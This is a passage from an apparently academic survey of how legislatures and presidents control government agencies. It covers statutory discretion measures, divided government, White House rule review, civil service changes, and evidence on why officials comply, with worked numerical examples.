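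The estimate for divided government is less certain than it looks. Control of government changes with elections, so the 257 laws come from only 23 Congresses that can be compared. The regressions treat the laws as 292 observations, partly because some went to more than one committee. If laws passed by the same Congress resemble each other for reasons other than divided government, the true margin of error is wider than the reported one.

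Timing is another difficulty, because divided government was more common in the second half of the period, when discretion was falling anyway. Two exceptions to the theory fit this downward trend. Discretion was unusually high at the start of Nixon's presidency, although the Democrats controlled Congress, and unusually low throughout Carter's, although his own party controlled it.

Party conflict also seems to have had little effect on whether Congress delegated at all. Of the 25 laws with no delegation, 14 (56 percent) passed under divided government, slightly less than the 61 percent for the whole sample. Five of the twelve laws with the most discretion also passed under divided government, including those that created NASA and expanded federal aid for science education. A Democratic Congress gave that authority to a Republican president in 1958, the year after the Soviet Union launched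 the first satellite, evidently because urgency and its own limited knowledge outweighed its distrust.

Finally, the president's party is an imperfect measure of what an agency wants. A Republican Congress might trust a Republican president and still distrust career officials at the Environmental Protection Agency. A president can also veto a statute that limits his appointees' discretion, and Craig Volden (2002) included the veto in a later model.

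### When legislators lack the means

Distrustful legislators may still write a vague law if they cannot write a more detailed one. Like Epstein and O'Halloran, Huber and Shipan (2002), in *A Comparative Theory of Legislation, Discretion, and the Policymaking Process*, start from the idea that politicians have more reason to write detailed statutes as their aims diverge from those of officials. They add that the level of detail also depends on the legislature's capacity to draft such statutes, whether other institutions would control the agency anyway, and whether the two chambers can agree.

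In the chemical example, suppose the legislature's loss is the square of the distance between policy and 4, its preferred level. Under a vague statute, the agency sets policy at 7 and the legislature's loss is 9. Under a detailed one, policy is 5 and the loss is 1, so the detail reduces the loss by 8.

If a legislature with a large professional staff has to give up 3 to write the detailed text, it will write it. If a part-time legislature with few staff would have to give up 9, it will pass the vague law, although it distrusts the agency just as much. If a court or a review committee had a three-in-four chance of bringing policy back to 5 without the detail, the detail would be worth only 2, and even the professional legislature would leave it out. If the agency already wanted 5, the detail would be worth nothing to either legislature.

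When the two chambers are in conflict, they find it harder to settle each clause, and one of them may side with the governor and prefer to give his officials more discretion. So in this theory, the most detailed statutes come from a capable legislature whose chambers agree with each other and both distrust the executive.

Congress is a poor place to test most of this because its drafting capacity and legal powers change slowly. US states differ in both and legislate on many of the same subjects. Huber and Shipan (2002), in *The Design of Laws Across Separation of Powers Systems*, therefore compared every bill the states enacted over two years that affected recipients of Medicaid, the joint federal and state health programme for people with low incomes. They used the length of the legislation to measure its detail. They had already found in a case study of Michigan that divided government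 mattered.

*Legislatures and Statutory Control of Bureaucracy* (2001), by Huber, Shipan and Pfahler, analyzed state Medicaid laws from 1995 and 1996. States wrote more detailed laws when the party opposing the governor controlled both chambers. More professional legislatures also wrote more detailed laws, as did those without another easy way to control agencies, such as the power to veto their rules.

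This evidence avoids the timing problem in the study of Congress, because all the laws come from the same two years. But states may write more detailed laws for reasons other than distrust of today's officials. Legislators who expect to lose the next election may write detailed laws to bind their successors, which would be a response to coalitional drift. A party that favours larger programmes may also need more words to set them up. Huber and Shipan tested for both, along with the effects of recent changes in party control.

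The finding about professional legislatures is the easiest to explain without distrust. Legislators with more staff probably write longer laws on every subject, even when they have no disagreement with the agency. Staffing is a weaker explanation for the finding about divided government, because a legislature does not gain staff when the other party wins the governorship.

Huber and Shipan extended the test to labour laws in parliamentary democracies, where the cabinet usually controls both the legislature and the ministries. Distrust can still arise when two parties govern together, because one runs the labour ministry and the other has to worry about what its partner's minister will do with a vague law. Coalition and minority governments wrote longer labour laws than single-party majorities did. Laws were shorter where cabinets changed often and ministers had less time to learn how to draft.

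The parliamentary results matter because they come from a different form of government and a different policy field. They are the hardest to interpret, though, because countries have different drafting traditions. British statutes, for example, tend to be longer than continental ones on the same subject, partly because British judges have traditionally read statutes narrowly and drafters try to foresee every case.

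### Does a longer law leave less discretion?

Word counts can be misleading as a measure of discretion. Congress could set a benzene limit of one part per million in about a dozen words, and that would leave little discretion. The sentence on toxic materials in the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 has about 70 words. It requires the Secretary of Labor to protect workers' health "to the extent feasible", on the best available evidence, and leaves him to work out what is feasible.

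A whole statute can also be long and still leave agencies much to decide. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 fills more than 800 pages and, by the law firm Davis Polk's count, required nearly 400 new rules. Its length reflects how many subjects it covers and how much work it gives to regulators.

Huber and Shipan defend length as an informative measure when laws deal with the same subject. If two states regulate how Medicaid patients choose a health plan, the longer law will usually contain more instructions. They also read samples of the laws and found that most of the text described policy. This makes length a reasonable measure for Medicaid laws, but it does not justify comparing a tax law with a defence law by page count. Even within Medicaid, a state may write a longer law because it covers more services.

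Epstein and O'Halloran avoid this problem by counting provisions that grant authority, but their score has other weaknesses. Each kind of constraint lowers the score by one-fourteenth of r. A requirement to send Congress an annual report therefore counts as much as a requirement that Congress approve every agency decision before it takes effect, although the approval requirement could leave the agency with almost no power.

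The score also misses some of the most direct limits on discretion. The farm law's provision letting officials set price supports between 60 and 90 percent of parity counts as a delegation, and it would count the same if the range were 0 to 90 or 89 to 90. The earlier models of delegation are about the width of that range, so the score does not measure quite what they predict.

Summaries can leave out grants of authority too. The Internal Revenue Code of 1954 has a score of zero, and its summary listed 71 provisions. Yet the code authorised the Treasury to issue "all needful rules and regulations" to enforce it, and the Treasury has used that power to write many volumes of them. Congress wrote tax law in unusual detail, but it still left the executive some decisions. In *How Many Major US Laws Delegate to Federal Agencies?* (2022), Clouser McCann and Shipan concluded that almost all major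 laws delegate to agencies, whereas by Epstein and O'Halloran's coding about one in ten did not.

The two measures can therefore disagree about the same law. Dodd-Frank would seem to leave agencies little discretion if we counted its words, but a great deal if we counted its grants of authority. Yet both lines of research found less discretion when the legislature and the executive were in conflict. Their agreement is more convincing because the measures differ, since an error that exaggerated the effect in one would be unlikely to do the same in the other.

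Even so, both measures may share a bias. A divided government can often pass a law only by including something for each side. This adds provisions and conditions that would make the law look tighter by either measure, though they have little to do with controlling the agency. Researchers could test for this by separating clauses that instruct an agency from clauses that give benefits directly to a favoured group. If distrust is the cause, only the instructions should become more detailed.

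### Having computers read the statutes

The early studies covered only a few hundred major laws or two years of one programme because coding laws by hand is slow. Software can now process many more. In *Measuring Discretion and Delegation in Legislative Texts* (2021), Vannoni, Ash and Morelli used software to analyse the grammar of each sentence in state laws and identify who is to act, what they are to do, and whether the law permits or requires it. For example, "the commissioner may grant a licence" gives the commissioner a choice, while "the commissioner shall grant a licence within 30 days" imposes a duty.

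They found that state laws became more detailed after reforms that made agencies more independent. This usefully adds to the earlier studies by measuring a change in the agencies' position instead of inferring distrust from the governor's party. They also found that legislatures delegated more to governors under unified government, as Epstein and O'Halloran had found for Congress.

The first result is hard to reconcile with Gailmard and Patty's model, in which job security leads officials to gain expertise and legislators to give them discretion. The states seem to have responded first to the loss of control. Both could be true if expertise takes years to develop. Laws should then become more detailed soon after a reform and less detailed later.

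The political scientist Fabio Franchino had coded many provisions of European Union law by hand, recording where they granted authority and where they constrained it. In *Understanding Delegation Through Machine Learning* (2020), Anastasopoulos and Bertelli trained a program on a random tenth of these provisions. The program reproduced the original measures closely enough to replicate one of the main findings. They then applied it to all the directives and regulations the EU and its predecessors had adopted from 1958 to 2017.

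A program trained this way learns to imitate the people who coded the examples. If they gave a trivial grant of authority the same weight as an important one, the program will too. It solves the problem of sample size because it can code many more laws, but researchers still have to decide what to count.

The program will also make some mistakes. Suppose 30 percent of provisions delegate authority under unified government and 26 percent under divided government, and the program correctly classifies 90 percent of the provisions that delegate and 90 percent of those that don't. It will classify 34 percent and 30.8 percent as delegating. Both figures are too high, and the gap shrinks from 4 points to 3.2. Random mistakes of this kind make the effect of party conflict look smaller than it is, so they cannot explain why researchers keep finding one. Systematic mistakes are a more serious problem.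 For example, many drafters now write "must" where they once wrote "shall", and a program trained mostly on old laws could count this change of style as a change in discretion.

### Dividing the authority

Legislators who distrust an agency can also leave a statute loosely worded and give someone else part of the power to carry it out. In *Divided Government and the Fragmentation of American Law*, Farhang and Yaver (2016) studied how US laws from 1947 to 2008 distributed this power. Congress split it much more under divided government, and also when the majority was less sure of keeping control.

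Suppose the chemical law lets policy change from 4 only if a second agency agrees, and the second agency wants 5. It will refuse anything above 6, because it would prefer 4. The first agency still wants 9, and the president would still protect it at 7, but it can now get no further than 6. The clause that creates this veto might be a single line, so it would add little to a word count. Epstein and O'Halloran's index would include it, since one of the fourteen constraints is a requirement that another agency or the president approve a decision, but it would lower the score no more than a requirement to file an annual report would.

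## Who controls an agency that answers to both president and Congress?

Even when a law puts a single agency in charge, the president, both chambers of Congress and many committees all have some power over it. If these principals cannot agree to stop the agency, it can escape their control. But having several principals can also leave the agency with less discretion than any one of them would have allowed.

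### Powers that need agreement and powers that do not

In the workplace chemical example, no new law can overturn a policy between 2 and 7, because the House, the Senate and the president would all have to agree on it.

The president and Congress can also each punish the agency on their own. Suppose the president will dismiss the agency's head for any policy below 5, and a Senate committee chair will open a hostile investigation into any policy above 6. A head who wants to avoid both has to stay between 5 and 6, even though no law requires it. If the president insisted on at least 6 and the chair on at most 5, no policy would avoid both punishments, so the head would have to accept one of them or put off the decision.

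Disagreement therefore protects an agency from penalties its principals must impose jointly, but not from those each can impose alone.

| Instrument | Use | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|---|
| President: appointments | Put allies in charge and dismiss opponents | The Senate confirms top officials, but the president can dismiss most of them alone |
| President: regulatory review | Change or delay draft rules | Nobody's, within the limits of the statute |
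| President: budgets | Propose more or less money for an agency | Congress decides |
| President: directives | Tell agencies what to work on | Nobody's, within the limits of the statute |
| President: personnel rules | Make career staff easier or harder to dismiss | Nobody's, within the civil service laws |
| Congress: statutes | Change an agency's powers or overturn its rules | Both chambers and the president, or two-thirds of each chamber |
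| Congress: appropriations | Cut funds or forbid a use of them | The same, though either chamber can refuse new money |
| Congress: hearings | Question and embarrass officials | One committee's |
| Congress: confirmation | Reject a nominee or extract promises | The Senate's |

The president can use most of his instruments alone, while the strongest ones Congress has require agreement among people who often disagree.

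### Why discretion is hard to take back

Justice Gorsuch described delegation as a ratchet because a president can veto any bill that takes a power back. Volden (2002) had already built the veto into a model of delegation. According to Wikisum's notes on his article, Epstein and O'Halloran had claimed that adding a veto would leave their predictions about divided government unchanged, and Volden showed that it would change them. The predictions depend on how each side's preferences compare with the existing law, as well as with each other.

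Suppose Congress wants a policy of 4 and the agency does what the president wants. Under a president who also wants 4, Congress passes a law that lets the agency choose anything from 0 to 10. The next president wants 7, so the agency moves to 7. Congress passes a bill to cap policy at 5, but the new president vetoes it. If the original law had included that cap, the new president would have asked Congress to lift it, and Congress would have refused. Policy ends at 7 without the original cap and at 5 with it, although Congress and each president have the same preferences in both cases.

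A Congress that foresees this may be cautious even with a president it trusts. Suppose a broad law is worth 3 more to Congress than a detailed one under a friendly president, but 5 less under a hostile one. The president is friendly now, and the chance of a hostile one in the next period is p. If Congress could replace the law whenever it wanted, it would always start with a broad one. If it can't change the law later, the broad law's expected advantage over the two periods is 3 + 3(1 − p) − 5p, or 6 − 8p, so Congress chooses it only when p is below 3/4.

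An expiry date would help Congress, because the president would need its consent to keep the agency's discretion. But it would also put a programme that Congress likes at risk if the president were willing to let it lapse.

There is evidence that new laws grant agencies less discretion under divided government. Volden argues that agencies may still have as much discretion overall, because presidents can defend what earlier laws gave them.

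### When each overseer leaves the work to the others

Principals can lose control of an agency even when they fully agree on what it should do. *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* (Gailmard 2009) models two legislative committees that both want an agency to carry out a project cheaply. The committees see how much the agency spends but cannot tell necessary spending from waste. Either committee can pay for an audit, and both learn the result.

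Suppose learning the truth is worth 20 to each committee. If a fully reliable audit costs 30, neither will pay for it, though it is worth 40 to them together. If it costs 15, one committee will pay and the other will benefit without paying. If it costs 45, it isn't worth buying even for both. The problem arises when an audit costs between 20 and 40. Publicity can sometimes solve it, since a chair who expected to gain another 12 from exposing waste would pay the 30.

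Better audits can make the committees worse off. Suppose an audit costs 4.5 and has a 60 percent chance of finding the truth. A second, independent audit raises the chance that at least one succeeds from 60 to 84 percent, which is worth 0.24 × 20 = 4.8 to the committee that pays for it. That exceeds the cost, so both committees audit, and their joint gain is 0.84 × 40 − 9 = 24.6.

If each audit's success rate rises to 70 percent, a second audit adds only 21 percentage points to the chance of finding the truth. That is worth 4.2 to the committee paying for it, less than the audit's cost of 4.5, so only one committee acts. The chance of finding the truth falls from 84 to 70 percent, and the joint gain falls to 0.7 × 40 − 4.5 = 23.5.

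The committees also weaken each other's incentives for the agency to cut costs when they don't know its true costs. An agency with low costs can claim that its costs are high and take credit for savings that required no effort. To make this false claim less rewarding, a committee asks for less cost-cutting from agencies that report high costs. When two committees each do this, neither takes into account the savings the other loses.

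In a simple version of Gailmard's model, the committees would get 1 unit of effort from the agency if they knew its true costs. Suppose instead that they know only that its unavoidable cost is equally likely to lie anywhere in some range, and the actual cost is z above the bottom of that range. A single principal would get 1 − z units of effort, and two acting separately would get 1 − 2z. If z = 0.3, going from one principal to two acting separately reduces effort from 0.7 to 0.4.

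If outsiders volunteer the information, as in fire-alarm oversight, the committees have less reason to leave oversight to each other. Gailmard's argument applies better to facts that interest groups do not know, such as how cheaply an agency could run a programme. He suggests that Congress may have expanded committee staffs in 1946 partly to make this oversight easier. Party leaders could also require committees to oversee agencies if they thought it worth the effort.

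### How White House review might help Congress

Since 1981, executive agencies have had to send important draft rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, before publishing them. Wiseman (2009), in *Delegation and Positive-Sum Bureaucracies*, reports that in 1981, fewer than 10 percent of rules changed after OIRA intervened. By 2001, agencies changed or withdrew nearly 70 percent of the rules it reviewed.

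This looks like a gain for the president at the expense of Congress. For example, after a 1982 study found that nearly 80 percent of US grain elevators were at risk of dust explosions, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) set out to regulate them. After long dealings with OIRA, the final rule exempted more than 90 percent of elevators from dust controls. Moe and his co-authors argued that Congress would like to abolish OIRA but could not organise itself to do so.

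Wiseman offers another explanation for its survival. Suppose Congress wants a policy of 0, an agency wants 2 and the president wants 3. OIRA acts for the president, but it finds large changes to a rule harder to make than small ones. If its loss is the square of the final policy's distance from 3 plus the square of the change it makes, it will move any proposal halfway towards 3. An agency that knows OIRA will intervene will therefore propose 1 and get the 2 it wants.

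Usually the agency can't be sure, because nobody knows which rules voters will notice. Suppose half of all rules turn out to matter only to the president's supporters and half only to Congress's, and OIRA changes only the rules that matter to the president. The agency's best proposal is then 1.8, which OIRA raises to 2.4 when the president cares and otherwise leaves alone. Without review, the agency would set every rule at 2, so review gives each branch a better result on the rules it cares about.

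Congress loses from review if too many rules matter to both branches. With these ideal points and the remaining rules divided evenly, Congress gains only if fewer than about 27 percent of rules matter to both. In Wiseman's numerical example the share is a third, which leaves Congress slightly worse off. He finds that Congress is more likely to gain when its ideal point is close to the president's and far from the agency's.

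Some agencies seem to ask for more than they expect to get. OSHA proposed that workers with certain injuries receive full pay while unable to do their normal jobs, and OIRA had this reduced to 90 percent of take-home pay, cutting the estimated cost by nearly $350 million a year. Officials later said they had never expected to keep full pay and had left it in the draft so they could concede it. This supports Wiseman's account of how agencies behave, but it does not show that Congress preferred the result. His argument also depends on large changes taking OIRA more effort than small ones. If every intervention took the same effort, the agency could not limit OIRA's changes in this way.

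### Which branch has the advantage?

Moe argued that presidents have a stronger motive and better means to control agencies than Congress does. Voters hold presidents responsible for the government as a whole, so presidents want agencies to follow one programme, while legislators care more about particular districts and industries. Presidents can also act first and leave Congress to organise a response.

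Kagan argued in *Presidential Administration* that presidential control makes agencies accountable. She also argued that when a statute gives a decision to the head of an executive agency, courts should presume that Congress allows the president to direct that decision unless the statute indicates otherwise. Her main example of presidential control was Bill Clinton, who issued formal directives to agencies and then announced their actions as his own.

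The case for congressional influence starts with Congress's power to create agencies and decide what they may spend. Members can serve on the same committee for decades, while a political appointee often leaves within a few years. Officials who expect to deal with the same committee under the next president have reason to keep it satisfied. Feinstein adds that oversight is an understudied source of congressional power, although Congress is poorly organised to carry it out.

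A president's attempts to gain more control over an agency can also leave him with less. Lewis (2011) argues that presidents add political appointees partly to reward supporters, and that this can make agencies harder to control. An appointee chosen for work on a campaign may not know how to get a rule written. Bednar (2025), in *Presidential Control and Administrative Capacity*, makes the related point that to carry out his policies, a president needs both authority over an agency's work and experienced agency staff who understand the subject and the process.

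Conflict inside an agency can slow its work too. Feinstein and Wood (2023) found that agencies whose appointees and career staff were further apart politically took longer over rules and issued fewer and shorter ones, but were just as likely to finish the rules they proposed. Feinstein and Wood think the extra time lets appointees consult outside experts who share their politics, so the delay need not mean career staff are resisting.

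### What happened when the leadership changed

In *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, Wood and Waterman (1991) followed the outputs of seven agencies through the end of Jimmy Carter's presidency and the start of Ronald Reagan's. All seven responded to political intervention. New appointments had the largest effect, ahead of budgets, legislation, signals from Congress and reorganisations.

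Even in a study that follows one agency over time, it is hard to separate influences that arrive together. Reagan's appointees, for example, took office as the Senate changed hands and public opinion moved to the right. The result also cannot be credited to the president alone, since the Senate confirms appointees and can reject those it finds too extreme.

The response may not last, either. According to Wikisum's notes on an earlier article by Wood, Reagan's campaign against the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduced regulation only for a while. An appointment can quickly change what an agency does, but the career staff, the statute and the groups that sue the agency usually remain.

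### More committees, less influence

The 9/11 Commission wanted each chamber of Congress to have a single committee overseeing homeland security. Congress instead left 108 committees and subcommittees overseeing the Department of Homeland Security. Scholars disagreed about whether several committees would notice more problems and put more pressure on an agency, or obstruct each other and leave the work undone.

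In *Influencing the Bureaucracy*, Clinton, Lewis and Selin (2014) surveyed 6,690 federal executives and programme managers in 2007 and 2008, of whom 2,225 in 128 agencies and bureaus gave at least partial answers. They asked how much influence various groups had over the agency's policy decisions, and how many congressional committees actively oversaw it. They then subtracted the committees' influence from the White House's to get a score between −4 and 4.

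Officials who reported more committees also reported a larger advantage for the White House. Across agencies, moving from "1–2" committees to "3–4" was associated with a 0.22 increase in the score, nearly a third of a standard deviation. Among officials in the same agency, the increase was only 0.07 to 0.09, about a tenth of a standard deviation. The larger estimate may partly reflect unmeasured differences between agencies, although Clinton and colleagues controlled for the number of policy areas an agency covered and whether it handled the president's priorities.

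Two facts make it less likely that the number of committees overseeing an agency was a response to growing presidential power. Chamber rules largely fix which committees oversee an agency in the short run, and officials who saw growing White House involvement did not report more active committees.

Disagreement between committees could explain the result, and so could the tendency to leave oversight to others. For 30 agencies, Clinton and colleagues compared the views of career executives with those of the relevant committees. Twenty-five agencies had committees on both sides, so some committee would probably oppose a move in either direction. Seventeen agencies were between the median members of the House and Senate, so the two chambers would struggle to agree on a law to move those agencies either way, as in the workplace chemical example.

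But when they included both the number of committees and the spread of their views, only the number predicted White House influence. That fits Gailmard's model, in which oversight fails even when committees agree. The evidence is weak because the sample had only 30 agencies, and nearly all of them faced many committees with conflicting views.

The score also misses changes that affect both branches. If an important programme attracts more attention from everyone, committees may gain influence while the White House gains more. The survey covers one Congress, in which Democrats faced a Republican president near the end of his second term. The survey is fairly good evidence that extra committees do not give Congress an advantage over the president, but it does not show that removing some would restore Congress's influence.

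### White House review of the independent agencies

Until 2025, presidents exempted independent agencies from OIRA's review of rules. On 18 February 2025, President Trump signed an order, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies*, that requires them to submit important rules for review. It also lets the White House budget director adjust how the agencies spend their money, and requires agency staff to follow the president's and attorney general's legal interpretations. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but covers its supervision of banks.

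The Democratic Party challenged the order's application to the Federal Election Commission. In June 2025 a federal judge dismissed the case because the party had not shown that the administration was about to use the order against the commission. The judge did not decide whether the order was lawful. *Trump v. Slaughter* has since made the order much easier to enforce, because the president can now dismiss most commissioners who refuse to comply. He still cannot use review to set aside a statutory deadline or duty.

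Clinton and colleagues found that independent commissions were much more responsive to Congress than other agencies, by about 0.8 on the study's scale. At the time, commissioners were protected from dismissal and their commissions were exempt from White House review. If these protections explain the gap, a new survey should find that it has narrowed. If the gap persists, the commissions' ties to their congressional committees probably matter more.

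### Less protection for policy staff

Trump has also made it easier to dismiss career officials who work on policy. He created a category for them, Schedule F, in October 2020. President Biden abolished it in January 2021, and in 2024 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal employment rules, issued a rule to protect staff from being moved into such a category against their will. Trump revived the plan on his first day back in office, and it became Schedule Policy/Career.

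The personnel office completed the new rule in February 2026 and estimated that the category would cover about 50,000 positions, or 2 percent of the federal workforce. Agencies are supposed to keep hiring for these positions on merit, but the people in them lose the usual procedures before dismissal and the right to appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent body that hears federal employees' cases. The president must choose the positions in a further order before anyone is reclassified.

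Unions have challenged the plan in court. The civil service laws let the president exempt jobs of a "policy-determining" or "policy-making" character from the usual protections. The challengers argue that Congress meant only political appointees, who change with each president. The administration says the words also cover career staff who help make policy. *Slaughter* did not settle this dispute, because it concerned agency heads rather than their employees.

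Officials should be more likely to carry out a president's instructions if they know he can dismiss them. But if Gailmard and Patty are right about job security, fewer officials will develop the expertise needed to make those instructions work. Less obviously, officials who fear dismissal may be slower to tell a committee that their agency is departing from a statute, which would make oversight harder for Congress at a time when it needed more of it.

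A later president could abolish the category, as Biden did with its predecessor. Congress could protect these employees more permanently by changing the civil service laws, but a president who wanted to keep the power to dismiss them could veto the bill.

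## Do officials comply because they are watched or because they agree?

A president who can dismiss an agency's head still depends on thousands of officials he will never meet. Most of the models so far treat an agency as one actor with one ideal point, which leaves out this difficulty. Brehm and Gates (2015), in *Bureaucratic Politics Arising from, Not Defined by, a Principal-Agency Dyad*, prefer to study individual officials because this makes it easier to specify how control works and to check whether it does. They accept that treating the agency as a unit can explain its overall performance well.

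For individual officials, the puzzle is why they carry out policies they could quietly neglect.

### Deterrence and selection

One answer is deterrence, which works on a single official as it does on an agency. Suppose an inspector saves 2 units of effort by writing up a visit she never made. If being dismissed would be as bad for her as 20 units of effort, she will make the visit as long as her supervisor checks more than one report in ten. If civil service rules limit the penalty to a reprimand, which is only as bad as 4 units, the supervisor has to check more than half.

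The other answer is that agencies hire people who want to do the work, and that professional norms and colleagues account for most of the remaining compliance. Suppose 40 of an office's 100 inspectors make every visit whether or not anyone checks. Each of the other 60 would lose 20 if caught, and the supervisor has time to check five reports. Even if she picks all five from those 60 inspectors, each has only about an 8 percent chance of being caught, which is too low to deter them, so only 40 visits take place.

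If careful hiring raises the number of conscientious inspectors to 90, at least 90 visits take place. If the supervisor also knows who the other ten are, she can use all five of her checks on them. Each then faces a 50 percent chance of detection, and all 100 visits take place. Careful hiring can therefore replace some monitoring and make the rest more effective.

When officials are not punished, they may be complying because they are watched or because they agree with their superiors, and the same is true of whole agencies. Better evidence comes from cases where either the monitoring or the agreement changes.

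### What officials learn from one another

Brehm and Gates (1997), in *Working, Shirking and Sabotage*, made the best-known case against deterrence. In their account, an official can work for a policy, avoid work, or work to undermine the policy. Supervisors have many subordinates and little time, and can seldom impose a serious penalty, so threats achieve little. Officials are also often unsure what a new policy requires, and they look to their colleagues for the answer. Brehm and Gates used computer simulations to trace how conduct spreads through an office in this way.

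Suppose each member of a large office watches three colleagues, chosen at random, and the next month does what most of them did. If 70 percent of the office works hard in the first month, 78 percent will in the second, 88 percent in the third and 96 percent in the fourth. If only 40 percent work hard at first, the share falls to 35 percent, then 28, then 20. Because of this imitation, two offices with the same rules and supervision can end up working very differently if they hired somewhat different people.

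Brehm and Gates compared these ideas with surveys of public employees, administrative records and observers' reports, including some on how police officers spent their shifts. Officials' attitudes to the work, and those of their colleagues, explained much more of the variation in effort than supervision did. A reviewer quoted by the book's publisher said its officials come across as "committed and hard workers".

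The finding about supervision is probably the weaker half of this result. Sensible supervisors spend most of their time on the subordinates who work least, so the data could show close supervision alongside poor work even if supervision improved that work. Many of the survey answers are also officials' descriptions of their own effort.

Supervisors can influence officials without threatening them. In *Teaching, Tasks, and Trust*, Brehm and Gates (2008) studied how middle managers in federal agencies, police departments and social service centres teach and support front-line staff. A manager who shows a new social worker how to handle a difficult case may change her conduct more than a manager who audits her files.

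### The forest rangers

Herbert Kaufman's *The Forest Ranger* (1960) is the classic study of how an agency can produce officials who agree with it. The US Forest Service put rangers in charge of remote districts of the national forests, where they lived among the ranchers and loggers they regulated and had plenty of opportunity to favour them. Yet in the five districts Kaufman studied, the rangers' decisions largely followed headquarters' policy.

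The Forest Service watched its rangers. Inspectors visited regularly, and rangers kept diaries of how they spent their time and filed many overlapping reports, so hiding one lapse would have meant falsifying several records. But Kaufman also gave much of the credit to how the service chose and trained its people. It recruited mainly from forestry schools, promoted from within, and moved rangers between districts before they grew too attached to local interests. In the end most rangers wanted to do what headquarters asked of them.

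The Forest Service used both methods at once, so the study cannot separate their effects. The diaries may have been accurate because the service had recruited honest people, or the rangers may have stayed honest because of the diaries.

Kaufman also worried that officials who thought so alike would be slow to accept new ideas. In the 1970s environmental groups sued to stop clear-cutting in national forests, a practice that many Forest Service foresters defended on professional grounds. The rangers had learned to share their profession's views, and those shared views may become an obstacle if a legislature later wants something else.

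### Agencies with supporters of their own

Daniel Carpenter argues in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) that some agencies have led politicians to accept policies those politicians would not have chosen themselves. He studied the Post Office and the departments of Agriculture and the Interior between 1862 and 1928.

Post Office officials began delivering mail to farms as an experiment in 1896. Until then, most farmers had to collect their mail in town. The service became popular, and the officials built support, independent of either party, among farmers, reformers and newspapers. They also had a reputation for running a huge operation well. Congress later approved a postal savings bank, which bankers had opposed, and a parcel service, which private delivery companies and small-town shopkeepers had opposed.

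The workplace chemical example shows why legislators might leave an agency's policy in place. They lose 9 when the agency sets policy at 7 instead of 4. If overruling a popular agency would lose them votes worth 10, they will leave the policy at 7, even though they understand what the agency has done and could reverse it.

One objection is that Congress may have approved these services simply because voters wanted them, which would be ordinary representation. Carpenter answers that officials helped create the demand by trying out new services and organising their supporters. He also points to the Interior Department, which had much the same formal relationship with Congress but lacked a comparable reputation and did not win the same autonomy. Comparing only three departments cannot rule out the effect of other differences between them, but it does make it hard to explain autonomy by legal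 structure alone.

### Career staff under Ronald Reagan

If officials comply because they agree, they should resist when a new president wants the opposite of what they have been doing. For *What Motivates Bureaucrats?* (2000), Marissa Martino Golden interviewed career staff at four agencies whose work the Reagan administration wanted to cut back or redirect. The agencies dealt with road safety, food aid, the environment and civil rights.

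Golden found less resistance than critics of bureaucracy would expect. Many officials argued with their new superiors in private and then did as they were told. The civil rights lawyers at the Justice Department resisted most. In 1982 about a hundred of them signed a protest against the administration's decision to allow tax exemptions for schools that discriminated by race. Golden attributed some of the difference to profession, because arguing is part of a lawyer's job.

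Fear may explain part of this compliance, because a political appointee could move an uncooperative official to a worse job. But many of the officials also told Golden that an elected president was entitled to set policy and that their job was to carry it out. So an official can comply with a policy even if she doesn't agree with it and doesn't expect to be caught neglecting it. Gailmard and Patty's model leaves out this possibility, because its officials care only about policy or material rewards.

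Interviews are weak evidence about motives, since officials have good reason to describe themselves as loyal. But Wood and Waterman's study of the same period found that agencies' output changed under new leadership, so the officials' accounts are at least consistent with what the agencies did.

### Working for the other party's president

In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023) measured how disagreement affects officials' work. They matched US federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations to identify the party of nearly two million employees.

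Political appointees held about 0.24 percent of positions, and they were 49 percentage points more likely to be Democrats under a Democratic president than under a Republican. The mix of parties among career officials hardly changed when the presidency did, so many of them must have worked for presidents from the party they opposed.

Spenkuch and colleagues then looked at more than 15,000 procurement officers, who award and oversee government contracts. They used about a million contracts for services and public works to test whether the same officer did better in years when the president came from her party. Their main measure was cost overrun, the percentage by which the final cost exceeded the agreed cost.

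| Contracts | Average overrun (percent) | Reduction when officer and president share a party (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18.6 | 1.1 |
| Below $25,000 | 11.6 | 0.4 (not statistically significant) |
| $25,000 or more | 28.2 | 1.8 |
| More predictable costs | 8.0 | 0.8 |
| Less predictable costs | 29.0 | 1.3 |

On a $100,000 contract, a reduction of 1.1 points cuts the average overrun of $18,600 by about $1,100. The effect was about the same size for Democrats and Republicans. Among contracts expected to last at least 148 days, delays were also shorter when the officer shared the president's party, by about 4 percent of the average delay.

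Spenkuch and colleagues think the effect is largest where an officer's own effort matters most. The results by contract size support this, but the results by predictability are less clear. The effect is larger in points on unpredictable contracts (1.3, compared with 0.8 on predictable ones) but smaller as a share of the average overrun (less than 5 percent, compared with 10 percent).

The researchers also checked other explanations. Officers did not get fewer or easier contracts when their party held the presidency, and supervisors did not seem to reward good results more in those years. Officers with larger overruns were no less likely to be promoted under either party. The remaining explanation is morale, and a large survey of federal employees gives it some support. Groups with more Democrats reported more effort and a stronger attachment to their agency's mission under Democratic presidents.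 This evidence is less direct, because the survey was anonymous and the researchers had to estimate each person's party from sex, minority status and department.

The study is good evidence that agreement affects effort even if the rewards for good work stay the same. But the effect is small, so most of what these officers do evidently does not depend on whether they voted for the president. Career incentives are an unlikely explanation for their effort, because overruns do not affect promotion. Professional habit seems a better explanation, although supervisors may watch for things the study did not measure, such as errors in paperwork.

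Some officials do resist. Meyer-Sahling (2021) used a survey of 1,700 Brazilian public servants under President Michel Temer, whose government many people considered illegitimate. He argues that those most committed to public service were more likely to speak out against policies they thought harmful, or even to sabotage them. Wirsching (2023) used response times to emergency calls in New York to study whether police officers pressured council members who disagreed with them about the police budget. She argues that officers with strong unions and secure jobs can slow down together to influence voters.

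Officials whose commitment makes close monitoring unnecessary under one government can therefore resist the next. Selecting committed officials works best when the agency's purpose stays the same, as it does for a fire service, and is less reliable when each election may change what politicians want from the agency.

### Giving officials more latitude

If officials comply mainly because someone checks on them, loosening the checks should make their work worse. Bandiera, Best and colleagues tested this in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (2021) with 600 procurement officers in Punjab, Pakistan, who bought ordinary supplies such as paper and printer ink. Officers normally needed approval from the Accountant General's office, which checked the paperwork before paying the seller and could demand more documents or delay payment.

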